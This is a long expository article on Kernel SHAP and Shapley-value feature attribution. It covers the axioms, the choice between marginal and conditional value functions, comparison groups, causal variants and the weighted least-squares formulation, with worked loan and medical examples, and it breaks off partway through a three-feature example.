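# Kernel SHAP feature attribution: what Shapley-value explanations can and cannot tell a person about a model's decisions

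## Feature attributions and the Shapley value

Kernel SHAP is a method for explaining a single prediction of a machine-learning model. It assigns each input feature a positive or negative number, and these numbers add up to the difference between that prediction and an average prediction. SHAP stands for SHapley Additive exPlanations, after the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. People usually see the result as a bar chart.

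Suppose a bank's model scores loan applicants on how likely they are to repay. Past applicants average 70, and the bank refuses anyone who scores under 60. One applicant scores 52 and receives a refusal with a chart of three bars: missed payments −12, income −9, and years in the current job +3. The bars sum to −18, the difference between the applicant's score and the average. Each bar is the part of that difference attributed to one feature of the application. The chart explains the score but not the refusal, because it doesn't include the cutoff of 60. The −12 bar also doesn't mean that clearing the missed payments would raise the score by 12 points.

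Each input to the model is a feature. For a model that reads images or text, a feature might be a patch of pixels or a word. The number a feature gets is its attribution. A chart like the bank's is a local explanation, which means it covers one prediction and not the whole model. The starting point of 70 is the base value, the model's output with every feature hidden. This is usually the average prediction over a set of reference inputs called the background data.

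The applicant could object to the chart on three grounds. Software estimates the numbers, and its estimates may be poor. The numbers could be accurate but irrelevant to the applicant's question, such as what to change before applying again. Or people could misread numbers that are both accurate and relevant. Each objection needs different evidence, and much confusion about SHAP comes from treating them as one.

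### Why hiding one feature at a time fails

Attribution is easy for a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. A feature's attribution can be its coefficient times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. If the bank's model awards half a point per thousand of income, and the applicant earns 18 thousand less than average, income gets −9. Multiplying the coefficient by the value itself would compare the applicant with someone whose value is zero, and zero can be arbitrary, as Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*. In their example, swapping which gender the data codes as 0 moves that feature's attribution from 0 to −10, though the model's predictions stay the same. Measuring from the average removes this dependence on the coding.

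Tree ensembles and neural networks are harder to explain because the effect of one feature can depend on the others. Hiding one feature at a time and measuring how far the output moves can therefore miss features that matter. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, show this with a model that returns 1 if at least one of its two inputs is 1. When both inputs are 1, hiding either one leaves the output unchanged, because the other is still 1. Each input gets an attribution of zero, even though they are the model's only inputs. Their effect shows up only if both are also hidden together.

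### The definition

The Shapley value therefore takes account of every combination of features. A coalition $S$ is a subset of the features that we treat as known while the rest stay hidden, and the value function $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are known. The Shapley value takes $v$ as given, but a model needs all its inputs, so somebody has to decide what its output should be when some are missing, typically by filling the gaps from the background data and averaging the outputs.

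Chen and colleagues use a company as their illustration. The features are employees, and $v(S)$ is the profit on a day when only the employees in $S$ come to work. How much of the full-staff profit should each of them get? If employee $i$ joins a group $S$ that was working without them, profit changes by $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$, which is $i$'s marginal contribution to that group. The Shapley value is a weighted average of these contributions over every group that $i$ could join:

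$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all features, $d$ is how many there are, and $|S|$ is the size of the coalition.

The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ when the features are revealed one by one in random order. The members of $S$ can be arranged in $|S|!$ ways before $i$, and the remaining features in $(d-|S|-1)!$ ways after it, out of $d!$ orders in total. The formula therefore averages what $i$ adds when it is revealed, over all possible orders. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes the value the same way, as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

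When $v$ comes from a model and a particular input, the Shapley value of a feature is its SHAP value for that prediction.

### An example with three features

Take a model with features A, B and C. Measured from the base value, its output is 2 if A is known, plus 4 if A and B are both known, plus 1 if C is known. That fixes $v$ for all eight coalitions:

- nothing known: 0
- A alone: 2; B alone: 0; C alone: 1
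- A and B: 6; A and C: 3; B and C: 1
- all three: 7

The three features can be revealed in six orders. In the order B, A, C, for example, revealing B leaves the output at 0, A then raises it to 6, and C raises it to 7.

| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| A, C, B | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| B, A, C | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| B, C, A | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| C, A, B | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| C, B, A | 6 | 0 | 1 |
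| Average | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The Shapley values are A = 4, B = 2 and C = 1, and they sum to 7, the full output. The subset formula gives the same values. For example, A's marginal contribution is 2 to the empty coalition and 6 to the coalition of B and C, each with weight 1/3, and 6 to B alone and 2 to C alone, each with weight 1/6. The weighted sum is 2/3 + 2 + 1 + 1/3 = 4.

The cruder methods miscount the 4 points that A and B produce together. Hiding one feature at a time from the full set gives A = 6, B = 4 and C = 1, a total of 11, because it counts those points twice. Revealing each feature by itself gives A = 2, B = 0 and C = 1, a total of 3, because it leaves them out. The 4 points are an interaction, an effect of features together that is not the sum of their separate effects, and the Shapley value splits it equally between A and B. Štrumbelj and Kononenko proved that one can always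 compute Shapley values by listing every interaction, however many features it involves, and dividing each equally among the features that take part.

### The axioms

Why average over orders, and not do something else? The usual defense is that the Shapley value is the only rule with four properties.

- Efficiency: the values sum to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$, the gap between the prediction and the base value.
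- Symmetry: if two features add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them, they get equal values.
- Null player (or dummy): a feature that adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.
- Additivity: if a value function is the sum of two others, each feature's value is the sum of its values under those two.

Shapley proved the uniqueness result in 1953. He used only three axioms because his version of efficiency also covered players who contribute nothing, according to the entry *Shapley value* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics.

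The A, B, C example contains most of the proof. We can split $v$ into three pieces. In the piece that adds 2 points when A is known, B and C are null players, so by efficiency A gets both points. In the piece that adds 4 when A and B are both known, C is a null player and the other two are interchangeable, so A and B get 2 each. The last piece gives C 1 point. By additivity, we can sum these shares to get 4, 2 and 1 for A, B and C, without averaging over orders. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) generalizes the argument. Every value function is a sum of such pieces, each contributing only when all the features in a certain group are known, so only one rule satisfies the axioms.

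Additivity is perhaps the least obvious property to require of an explanation, but it is useful in practice. For example, when a model's output is the sum of several hundred decision trees, one can compute the Shapley values for each tree and add them.

The proof establishes how to divide a given $v$, but not which $v$ to choose or whether the axioms are a good reason to rely on the resulting chart.

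### From game theory to SHAP

Štrumbelj and Kononenko were early in applying Shapley's rule to single predictions. Their first version, in 2009, retrained the classifier on each subset of the features. The 2010 version left the classifier unchanged, averaged its output over possible values of the ignored features, and sampled random feature orders instead of going through all of them. Their method gives a sensible answer for the either-or model on which the simpler method failed. With both inputs unknown and every combination equally likely, the expected output is 3/4; once either input is known, it is 1. The method splits the difference of 1/4 equally, so each input gets 1/8.

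Their paper also has a chart much like the bank's, for a passenger on the Titanic. The survival rate was 32%, and the model, a simple probabilistic classifier, predicted a 67% chance of survival for this passenger. Being female was the only feature that raised the prediction. Traveling third class lowered it, and being an adult lowered it slightly.

*Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (Datta, Sen and Zick, 2016) brought credit decisions into this research, in a study of opaque systems in lending, insurance and policing. In a 2017 Fortune article for a general audience, the researchers gave the example of Alice, an applicant whose loan a model has refused, and compared the factors in the decision to three judges. The first looks at credit scores and commonly votes for the loan. The second asks whether the applicant has paid off a home and almost always votes against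 it. The third casts the deciding vote against Alice because she doesn't own a car. How much a factor matters depends on how the others have voted, and the researchers used the Shapley value to account for that.

LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016, came from a line of work that did not use game theory. It switches parts of an input off, records the model's output each time, and fits a linear model to the results. Variants closer to the original input get more weight in the fit, though how much more was a matter of judgment. The fitted coefficients are the attributions.

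Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee brought the two lines of research together. Their short paper *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) first extended Štrumbelj and Kononenko's approach to cover other explanation methods. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), they observed that six existing methods, including LIME, all explain a prediction as a base value plus one number for each feature that is present. They also proved that a LIME-style regression returns Shapley values with one particular set of weights, called the Shapley kernel. Kernel SHAP estimates SHAP values by running that regression on a sample of coalitions.

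They also restated the argument for uniqueness in terms of three properties of an explanation. Local accuracy means that the base value and the attributions add up to the model's output. Missingness means that a feature absent from the input being explained has an attribution of zero. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a feature's marginal contribution stays the same or grows for every coalition, the feature's attribution does not fall.

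Popular tools violated consistency, even though it seems like an obvious requirement. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles*, compare two small decision trees for patients with fever or cough. The first gives a high output only when both symptoms are present. The second does the same but also increases the output whenever the patient has a cough. Cough matters more in the second tree, yet the standard importance measures for trees gave it less credit there.

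The uniqueness claim had a gap. Lundberg and Lee relied on a 1985 theorem by the game theorist H. Peyton Young, which also requires symmetry, and they argued that consistency already implies symmetry. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, a bachelor's thesis at the University of Amsterdam (Van Batenburg, 2025), gives a counterexample. Its rule adds the features in one fixed order and credits each with the resulting change in the model's output. This rule satisfies all three of Lundberg and Lee's properties, but it can give different results from the Shapley value. For example, a model might output 0 with no features known, 1 with either of two features known, and 3 with both. The features are interchangeable, so the Shapley value gives them 1.5 each, but the fixed-order rule gives 1 to the first and 2 to the second.

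Van Batenburg also found that the formula printed in the 2017 theorem can yield values that do not sum correctly, and proved a corrected version of the theorem that includes symmetry as a condition. SHAP values do satisfy symmetry, so these findings don't make them wrong, but the often-repeated claim that SHAP is the only method with those three properties is false as stated.

### The cost of an exact answer

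Each feature added to a model doubles the number of coalitions to evaluate, because every existing coalition can have the new feature either known or hidden. Three features make 8 coalitions, ten make 1,024, and twenty make just over a million. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at around twenty features. Each $v(S)$ is usually an average over rows of background data, so with 100 rows, a twenty-feature model would have to run more than 100 million times to explain one loan refusal.

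The main versions of SHAP differ in how they avoid evaluating every coalition separately. Tree SHAP uses the branching structure of decision trees to keep track of all the coalitions at once, so it computes exact values in time that grows far more slowly than the number of coalitions. Deep SHAP calculates contributions for small components of a neural network and passes them back layer by layer to the inputs, which is fast but generally approximate. Kernel SHAP works with any model because it only runs the model on chosen inputs and doesn't use its internal structure, but its estimates have sampling error.

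## What it means to leave a feature out

Computing $v(S)$ requires choosing values for the hidden features, and there is more than one reasonable rule for choosing them. Two analysts who use different rules can get different SHAP values for the same applicant and model, even if both evaluate every coalition exactly. The rule determines what the SHAP values measure, and so whether they answer the applicant's question.

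### Three rules for the missing values

Let $x$ be the applicant's input, $x_S$ the part of it that we treat as known, and $\bar S$ the set of hidden features. The simplest rule picks one reference input $x'$ and copies the hidden values from it:

$$v(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})$$

The fixed-baseline value function replaces the features left out of a coalition with values from a single reference input. The options that Sarpong and Commey list for this reference include all zeros, the average applicant and, for a photograph, a blurred copy. This method takes little computation because each coalition requires only one run of the model, but the attributions can change a great deal with the reference. A feature whose value matches the reference always gets an attribution of zero, because revealing it changes nothing.

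The marginal value function uses the background data instead of a single reference:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big] \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f\big(x_S, x^{(k)}_{\bar S}\big)$$

To compute the model's average output when some features are hidden, the software takes $K$ rows of background data, overwrites the known features in each row with the applicant's values, runs the model on these hybrids and averages the outputs. Hidden values from the same row stay together, so if older applicants tend to earn more, that pattern survives when age and income are both hidden, but the link between hidden and known features is lost. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call the resulting attributions Random Baseline Shapley, because they equal the average of the fixed-baseline attributions over randomly drawn baselines.

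The conditional value function keeps the link:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

Here the hidden values come from people who match the applicant on the known features. If the known feature is an income of 30 thousand, the average covers applicants who earn 30 thousand, using their debts and job histories.

Many papers call the marginal rule "interventional" or "off-manifold" and the conditional rule "observational" or "on-manifold". The manifold is the region of possible inputs that real data occupy. If the features are statistically independent, the two rules give the same result, because the known features carry no information about the rest.

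### What the 2017 paper defined and what Kernel SHAP computes

Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with the conditional rule and then simplify it in two steps:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big] \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big] \;\approx\; f\big(x_S, \mathbb{E}[X_{\bar S}]\big)$$

The expression on the left averages the model's output over the hidden features, given the known ones. If the features are independent, the hidden ones vary the same way whatever the known ones are, which gives the marginal rule in the middle. If the model is also linear, averaging its outputs gives the same number as running it once with the hidden features set to their means, which is the fixed baseline on the right.

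By default, Kernel SHAP computes the middle expression. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) points out that features are very rarely independent in data about real people. The bank's chart therefore most likely shows something other than SHAP values as the 2017 paper defined them. Sampling more coalitions will not remove this difference, because it only brings the estimate closer to the marginal value.

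### Two copies of one feature

The two rules give different results even for a very small model, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, which returns the first of its two inputs. In the data, the second input always equals the first, and both average 0. The output to explain is $f(1, 1) = 1$.

| Known | Marginal $v$ | Conditional $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

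The columns differ only where $x_2$ alone is known. The marginal rule then draws $x_1$ from the background data, where it averages 0. Under the conditional rule $x_1$ has to be 1, because every row with $x_2 = 1$ also has $x_1 = 1$.

The two features can be revealed in either order. The marginal rule gives SHAP values of 1 and 0, because $x_1$ adds 1 in both orders and $x_2$ adds nothing. The conditional rule gives each feature one half, because whichever comes first adds 1 and the other adds nothing.

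Which attribution is right depends on what the person wants to know. Suppose the two inputs are the same income figure stored in two databases. If an engineer wants to know which database could corrupt the score, the right answer is 1 and 0, because only an error in the first would do so. If an auditor wants to know which fields would let an outsider work out the score, the right answer is one half each, because either field is enough and the other adds nothing.

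When two features are correlated but not exact copies, the conditional rule shifts less credit between them than it would for exact copies. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) studies the model $f = x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$ at the input (1, 1, 1), where each feature is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. If the features are independent, the marginal and conditional rules both give 1, 2 and 3. If $x_2$ and $x_3$ have correlation $\rho$, their conditional values are $2 + \rho/2$ and $3 - \rho/2$, so a correlation of 0.8 gives 2.4 and 2.6. Their marginal values stay at 2 and 3, because in a linear model a feature's marginal value is always its coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean, whatever the correlations.

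The conditional rule satisfies the null player axiom even though it gives half the attribution to the unused copy, because the axiom concerns $v$, and revealing $x_2$ changes $v$ under that rule. Sundararajan and Najmi argue that people care about the model and not about $v$, so they require that a feature the model ignores get zero attribution. The conditional rule fails this requirement. In their test, a linear model of diabetes progression used three of ten features, and the conditional rule gave nonzero attributions to the other seven as well.

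They also show that researchers have chosen $v$ in many ways, including conditioning, drawing each feature separately and using a fixed baseline. The uniqueness proof takes $v$ as given, so it gives no reason to prefer one over another. They prefer the fixed baseline, for which they prove a uniqueness result stated in terms of the model itself.

### The causal argument for the marginal rule

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) defend the answer of 1 and 0, and with it Kernel SHAP's default. They start from the premise that a model's inputs cause its output. This is true regardless of what causes what outside the computer, because a program computes its output only from the numbers in its input fields.

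Their next premise is that measuring the effect of a cause means setting it while leaving everything else alone. Observing it is not enough, because other things vary along with it. If people with long job tenure also tend to be older, the average score of long-tenured applicants partly reflects their age. Typing "20" into the tenure field doesn't make anyone older. The other fields keep their usual distribution, and averaging the model's output over that distribution is exactly the marginal rule. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, where *do* marks a value that somebody has set,

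$$\mathbb{E}\big[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big]$$

where $Y$ is the model's output. It follows that Lundberg and Lee didn't need to assume independence. They had arrived at the correct formula by way of approximating an incorrect one. Janzing and colleagues wrote partly to discourage others from "improving" SHAP with better estimates of the conditional average.

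The argument is sound, but it only establishes what the marginal rule measures. Whether that quantity is the one a person wants depends on their question, and here it suits the engineer with two databases but not the auditor.

Experiments have not settled which rule to use, because each took one rule's values as the truth. Janzing and colleagues tested both rules on linear models, using simulated data and smartphone motion data, and found smaller errors with the marginal rule. But they measured error against the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean, which is the marginal value. Aas and colleagues measured error against the conditional values. In one of their simulations, with ten dependent features, Kernel SHAP had a mean absolute error of 1.182, compared with 0.199 for their best estimator. Both experiments show that software built for one rule estimates the other rule's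 values poorly.

The choice of how to leave a feature out can reverse an explanation, though. Aas and colleagues also trained a model to predict mortgage default from 28 features of customers' account activity, and sorted the features into twelve groups by correlation. For one customer, the group that raised the predicted risk most under their conditional estimate lowered it most under Kernel SHAP. The two methods agreed closely across customers on two individual features that were nearly independent of the rest. Checking the correlations in the data is therefore a quick way to find out how much the choice matters.

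They introduced the groups to make explanations easier to read, since ten correlated features can each look minor while mattering a lot together. In the two-copies example, grouping also removes the disagreement between the two rules, because the pair gets 1 under either, but the mortgage customer example shows that grouping doesn't always do this.

### Inputs that nobody has

The main complaint against the marginal rule is that it can combine values from different people into an applicant who couldn't exist. If age is known and job tenure is hidden, a 22-year-old applicant will at some point be given somebody else's 25 years in the same job. The training data contains no such person, and nothing constrains the model's output there, but that output still goes into the average.

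Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) point out in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* that models can agree on all real data and still have different marginal SHAP values. In the two-copies example, $f = 10x_1 - 9x_2$ gives every applicant the same output as $f = x_1$, because $x_2$ always equals $x_1$. The new model's marginal SHAP values at (1, 1) are 10 and −9, while its conditional values are still one half each.

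Someone could exploit this to hide a feature's influence. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The two networks made the same predictions for 98.5% of the data. Averaged over the dataset, the marginal SHAP value for sex fell to zero, while the conditional values for the two networks remained similar. Anyone auditing the second network with Kernel SHAP would see no attribution to sex on average, even though its decisions had hardly changed.

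Sundararajan and Najmi have the opposite worry about fairness: a bank may remove a sensitive feature from its model, but conditional SHAP values may still give that feature credit, which could lead people to believe that the model uses it. Chen and colleagues produced such a case with a linear model of five-year mortality, using health survey data on 25,535 people. The model did not include body mass index, but when they added it to the explanation, the conditional rule gave it credit and reduced the shares of the features that the model did use.

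These worries concern different kinds of discrimination. Marginal values can show whether a model uses the field for sex, at least if nobody has tampered with the model. Conditional values can show that the model's decisions correlate with sex, perhaps through other fields that stand in for it, but not whether the model uses the field for sex itself. Chen and colleagues add that a simple correlation analysis would also find such stand-ins.

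Frye and colleagues also ran a test whose right answer didn't depend on either value function. They simulated 10,000 data points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, all the features were noisy readings of one hidden value. In the other 1%, the first five features followed the opposite value. A model learned to detect these outliers with perfect accuracy, so a good explanation of why a point is an outlier should give its five largest attributions to those five features. The marginal rule failed this test for a quarter of the outliers when there was very little noise, and for two thirds at the highest noise level. The conditional rule made far fewer errors. Splicing two ordinary points can mix readings of opposite values, which makes the hybrid look like an outlier, so the marginal calculation included many outliers that the splicing had created.

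This is stronger evidence than the experiments that assume a rule from the start. But the task was chosen so that only the relationships between features matter, so a method that breaks those relationships was bound to struggle. The model does flag the hybrids as outliers, so the marginal rule's attributions describe its behavior correctly, but no real input would trigger that behavior.

### True to the model or true to the data

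Chen and colleagues propose choosing the rule according to the purpose of the explanation. Someone who wants to understand a particular model needs the marginal rule, because it gives attributions that are true to the model. Someone who uses a model to learn about the world, and would accept another model that predicts equally well, needs the conditional rule, whose attributions are true to the data.

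They demonstrate each. For the first, they trained a logistic regression to predict default on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value, reset up to ten of them to the average, one at a time, and recorded how far the predicted log odds of default fell. The marginal ranking produced a much larger fall. Because the model is linear in the log odds, resetting the feature with the largest marginal value changes the prediction most by construction. The result confirms the algebra but provides little evidence of how the rules would perform with a more complicated model.

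For the second, they took measurements of 1,000 genes in leukemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a Lasso regression, which tends to pick a few features from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking the genes by conditional SHAP values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal ones, because genes that the regression had dropped could still receive some of the credit. Fitting an Elastic Net regression instead also spread the credit among correlated genes, even with marginal SHAP values, because it keeps those genes together in the model.

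*True to the Model or True to the Data?* was partly a reply to the more critical *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), which concludes that such explanations generally fail to serve their purpose and advises against them except in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation.

Choosing by purpose resolves much of the dispute and fits the two-copies example well, but it doesn't solve the problem of hybrids. Both demonstrations use linear models, which behave predictably even on unrealistic inputs. With a neural network, an explanation that is true to the model also reflects whatever the network does with 22-year-olds who have 25 years of tenure, and an applicant has little reason to care about that behavior.

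### Estimating the conditional version

The conditional rule is also hard to apply in practice, because nobody knows the conditional distributions. Each coalition needs a different one, and exact matches in the data soon run out. If no other applicant shares this one's exact income, age or debt, fixing any one of those features leaves the applicant as the only match. Whichever feature comes first gets the whole gap between the prediction and the average, and the others get nothing. Averaged over all orders, every feature gets the same attribution, regardless of the model. Sundararajan and Najmi found that a tiny amount of noise in the diabetes data was enough to produce this result.

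An estimator therefore has to count near matches, or assume a shape for the data. Aas and colleagues try both. Two of their methods assume that the features follow a normal distribution, either directly or after a transformation, and compute the conditional distributions from its formulas. Another measures the distance $D$ between the applicant and every row of training data, using only the known features, and gives each row the weight

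$$w = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

in the average. A small $\sigma$ means that only close matches count, which makes the estimate noisy. As $\sigma$ grows, all rows count equally and the method turns back into ordinary Kernel SHAP. The weighting did well when few features were known and worse when there were many to match on, so their preferred method uses it for coalitions of up to three known features and a normal distribution for larger ones.

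Frye and colleagues use machine learning for the same task. One of their methods trains a generative model to fill in plausible values for the hidden features. The other trains a model to predict $v(S)$ directly from a partly hidden input, which is more stable but gives no filled-in examples to inspect. Both methods make the explanation depend on a second model, which has its own errors.

More recent work has tried to reduce the computation required. Every $v(S)$ takes a lot of computation under the conditional rule, and Olsen and Jullum (2024), in *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP*, suggest that this is probably why most software computes the marginal version. By changing how Kernel SHAP weights sampled coalitions, they reach the same accuracy as the standard software with 5% to 50% fewer evaluations. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*,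 needed explanations within milliseconds for fraud analysts, so they trained a network to output SHAP values in a single step. They did this for eight value functions, including a conditional one that gives more weight to nearby background rows. They excluded methods that need a generative model of the data because they considered them generally unsuited to live systems.

### Compared with whom?

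The background data also set the base value, so they determine whom the chart compares the applicant with. Sarpong and Commey list "Compared to what?" among the choices every attribution involves. In an example from Aas and colleagues, SHAP values divide up the difference between a driver's predicted crash risk and the average for everyone with a license, while LIME's coefficients refer to an average over similar drivers.

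A refused applicant could reasonably ask for a comparison with all applicants or with those the bank approved. Suppose that the bank's model is linear, that approved applicants score 78 on average, and that they earn 6 thousand more than applicants in general. At half a point per thousand, the income bar grows from −9 to −12. The other bars move for the same kind of reason:

| | Compared with all applicants | Compared with approved applicants |
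|---|---|---|
| Base value | 70 | 78 |
| Missed payments | −12 | −14 |
| Income | −9 | −12 |
| Years in current job | +3 | 0 |
| Score | 52 | 52 |

Job tenure counts in the applicant's favor in one column. It has no effect in the other, which compares the applicant with approved applicants, who have been in their jobs just as long. Both columns are correct for their comparison groups. If a chart isn't labeled with its comparison group, most readers probably won't realize that there was a choice of group.

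An applicant who wants to know about the refusal itself might learn more from a comparison with people who scored just above 60. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues include a rule for this kind of comparison that keeps only the background rows whose model output falls in a chosen range. A narrow range may leave few rows, which makes the averages noisier.

The dependence on a comparison group also explains a result that Sundararajan and Najmi cite against these methods. Suppose a model adds two independent features, each either 1 or 2, and we want to explain its output for the input (2, 2). If 90% of people have a 2 for the first feature and 10% have a 2 for the second, the attributions are 0.1 and 0.9, although the model treats the features identically. Sundararajan and Najmi regard this as a failure of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues reply that the result is correct because the rarer value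 contributes more to the difference between this input and the average. Their reply is convincing if the aim is to explain a difference from the average, since SHAP values divide up that difference.

### Effects on the score and effects in the world

In Janzing and colleagues' argument, an intervention means entering a different number in one of the model's input fields. They distinguish the value in the field from the fact about the person so that they make no claims about causes outside the computer. The word "interventional" can therefore mislead readers into treating the attributions as evidence of such causes.

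Marginal SHAP values are averages of how much the score changes when an input field is edited, such as changing income from 30 to 40 thousand. Actually getting a job that pays 10 thousand more may change the score by a different amount, because it also resets the years in the current job. The new job's effect on whether the person repays the loan is different again, since the model may have learned a pattern that isn't causal. Resetting a feature to its average in the LendingClub test was also an edit to a field, so the result doesn't show what a real applicant could achieve.

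In an example suggested by Frye and colleagues, disease severity, treatment intensity and mortality rise together, even though treatment lowers mortality among equally sick patients. In a made-up model of this example, the predicted risk of death starts at 10%, rises by 50 percentage points for a severe case and falls by 10 for intensive treatment. Half the patients are severe cases, half get intensive treatment, and 90% of severe cases get it. The predicted risk for a severe case under intensive treatment is 50%, compared with an average of 30% across all patients.

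The marginal rule divides the 20-point difference into +25 for severity and −5 for treatment. The conditional rule gives +13 and +7, because intensive treatment is a sign that a patient is very sick. A doctor who read the +7 as a harmful effect of the treatment would make a dangerous mistake. The −5 has the right sign, but only because the model has the right coefficient for treatment. Without a good measure of severity, the model could well have learned that treatment raises the risk, and the marginal value for treatment would have been positive too.

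Some value functions try to account for real-world causes. They set the known features, as the marginal rule does, but then let the hidden ones respond as they would in reality. Tom Heskes and colleagues introduced causal Shapley values of this sort in 2020. In the two-copies example, the result depends on which feature is the original. If $x_2$ causes $x_1$, then setting $x_2$ to 1 makes $x_1$ equal to 1 as well, and each feature gets one half. If $x_1$ causes $x_2$, setting $x_2$ does not change $x_1$, so $x_1$ gets 1 and $x_2$ gets 0. The data are the same in both cases, so the analyst needs another source for the causal structure. *cc-Shapley* (2026) argues in its subtitle that measuring feature importance "needs causal context". Oliveira e Silva and colleagues left causal variants out of their comparison, for much the same reason as the generative ones. Since $v$ is still an average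 of the model's outputs, even a correct causal diagram yields an effect on the predicted chance of repayment, which can differ from the effect on repayment itself.

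## Shapley values as a weighted least-squares fit

Once an analyst has chosen a value function, Kernel SHAP computes all the SHAP values together, rather than averaging marginal contributions one feature at a time. It fits one linear function to the coalitions' outputs, and the function's coefficients are the SHAP values.

With the Shapley kernel as the weights, the fitted coefficients are exactly the Shapley values, even if the linear fit is poor. This is surprising because a linear function gives each feature a single fixed effect, while in most models a feature's effect depends on which others are known.

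### The regression problem

The linear function starts from an intercept $\beta_0$ and adds one coefficient for each known feature:

$$g(S) = \beta_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \beta_i$$

The regression looks for the coefficients that bring $g(S)$ as close as possible to $v(S)$ over all $2^d$ coalitions, by minimizing a weighted sum of squared errors:

$$\sum_{S \subseteq N} \mu(S)\,\big[g(S) - v(S)\big]^2, \qquad \mu(S) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{s}\, s\,(d-s)}$$

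Here $s$ is the size of the coalition $S$, and $\binom{d}{s}$ is the number of coalitions of that size. The weights $\mu$ are the Shapley kernel. They depend only on coalition size, and a coalition has the same weight as its complement because swapping $s$ and $d-s$ leaves the formula unchanged. With four features, a coalition of one has weight $3/(4 \cdot 1 \cdot 3) = 1/4$, a coalition of two has weight $3/(6 \cdot 2 \cdot 2) = 1/8$, and a coalition of three has weight $1/4$.

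For the empty coalition and the full one, the formula divides by zero, which Lundberg and Lee treat as an infinite weight. Any error on those two coalitions, however small, would make the whole sum infinite, so the linear function has to match them exactly:

$$\beta_0 = v(\varnothing), \qquad \beta_0 + \sum_{i \in N} \beta_i = v(N)$$

The intercept is therefore the base value, and the second equation is the efficiency axiom. Software avoids the infinite weights by using the two equations to eliminate two of the unknowns, then fitting the rest to the other $2^d - 2$ coalitions.

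The proof in the 2017 paper gives the two special coalitions a finite weight and lets it grow without limit. Van Batenburg points out that this assumes without proof that the best fits approach the best fit under exact constraints as the weight grows. The assumption is correct for this problem, but van Batenburg avoids it by starting from the two equations.

Solving the full regression takes as many evaluations of $v$ as the Shapley formula does, so it saves no computation. But in the regression, every evaluation helps determine every coefficient, which is useful when there is only time to evaluate a sample of the coalitions.

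### Weight per coalition and weight per size

The kernel gives the most weight to coalitions in which almost everything is hidden or almost everything is known. How strong this preference looks depends on whether one counts single coalitions or all the coalitions of a given size. For ten features, the weights are:

| Features known | Coalitions of that size | Weight of each | Share of total weight |
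|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 9 | 10 | 0.1000 | 19.6% per size |
| 2 or 8 | 45 | 0.0125 | 11.0% per size |
| 3 or 7 | 120 | 0.0036 | 8.4% per size |
| 4 or 6 | 210 | 0.0018 | 7.4% per size |
| 5 | 252 | 0.0014 | 7.1% |

With ten features, a coalition of one feature has 70 times the weight of a coalition of five. But there are about 25 times as many coalitions of five, so the total weight at size one is less than three times the total at size five. Coalitions of sizes one and nine together have about 39% of the total weight, although they are only 20 of the 1,022 coalitions in the regression.

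It makes sense to weight these coalitions heavily because each one isolates a single feature. Income alone accounts for the difference between the output and the base value when it is the only known feature, and for the difference between the output and the full prediction when it is the only hidden one. When five of the ten features are known, the output reflects all five together and doesn't show how much each contributed.

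*Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2025) points out that the outputs for very small and very large coalitions also count for more in the Shapley value. The Shapley formula gives every coalition size the same total weight, and at the smallest and largest sizes that weight is divided among fewer coalitions. With ten features, what income adds to the empty coalition has a weight of 1/10 in income's Shapley value, compared with 1/1,260 for what it adds to one particular coalition of four features.

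### Solving the three-feature example

The example with features A, B and C is small enough to solve by hand. Its outputs were 2 for A alone, 0 for B, 1 for C, 6 for A and B, 3 for A and C, 1 for B and C, and 7 for all three. With three features, the kernel gives all six coalitions of one or two features the same weight, 1/3, so we can ignore the weights. The constraints set the intercept to 0 and make the three coefficients sum to 7.

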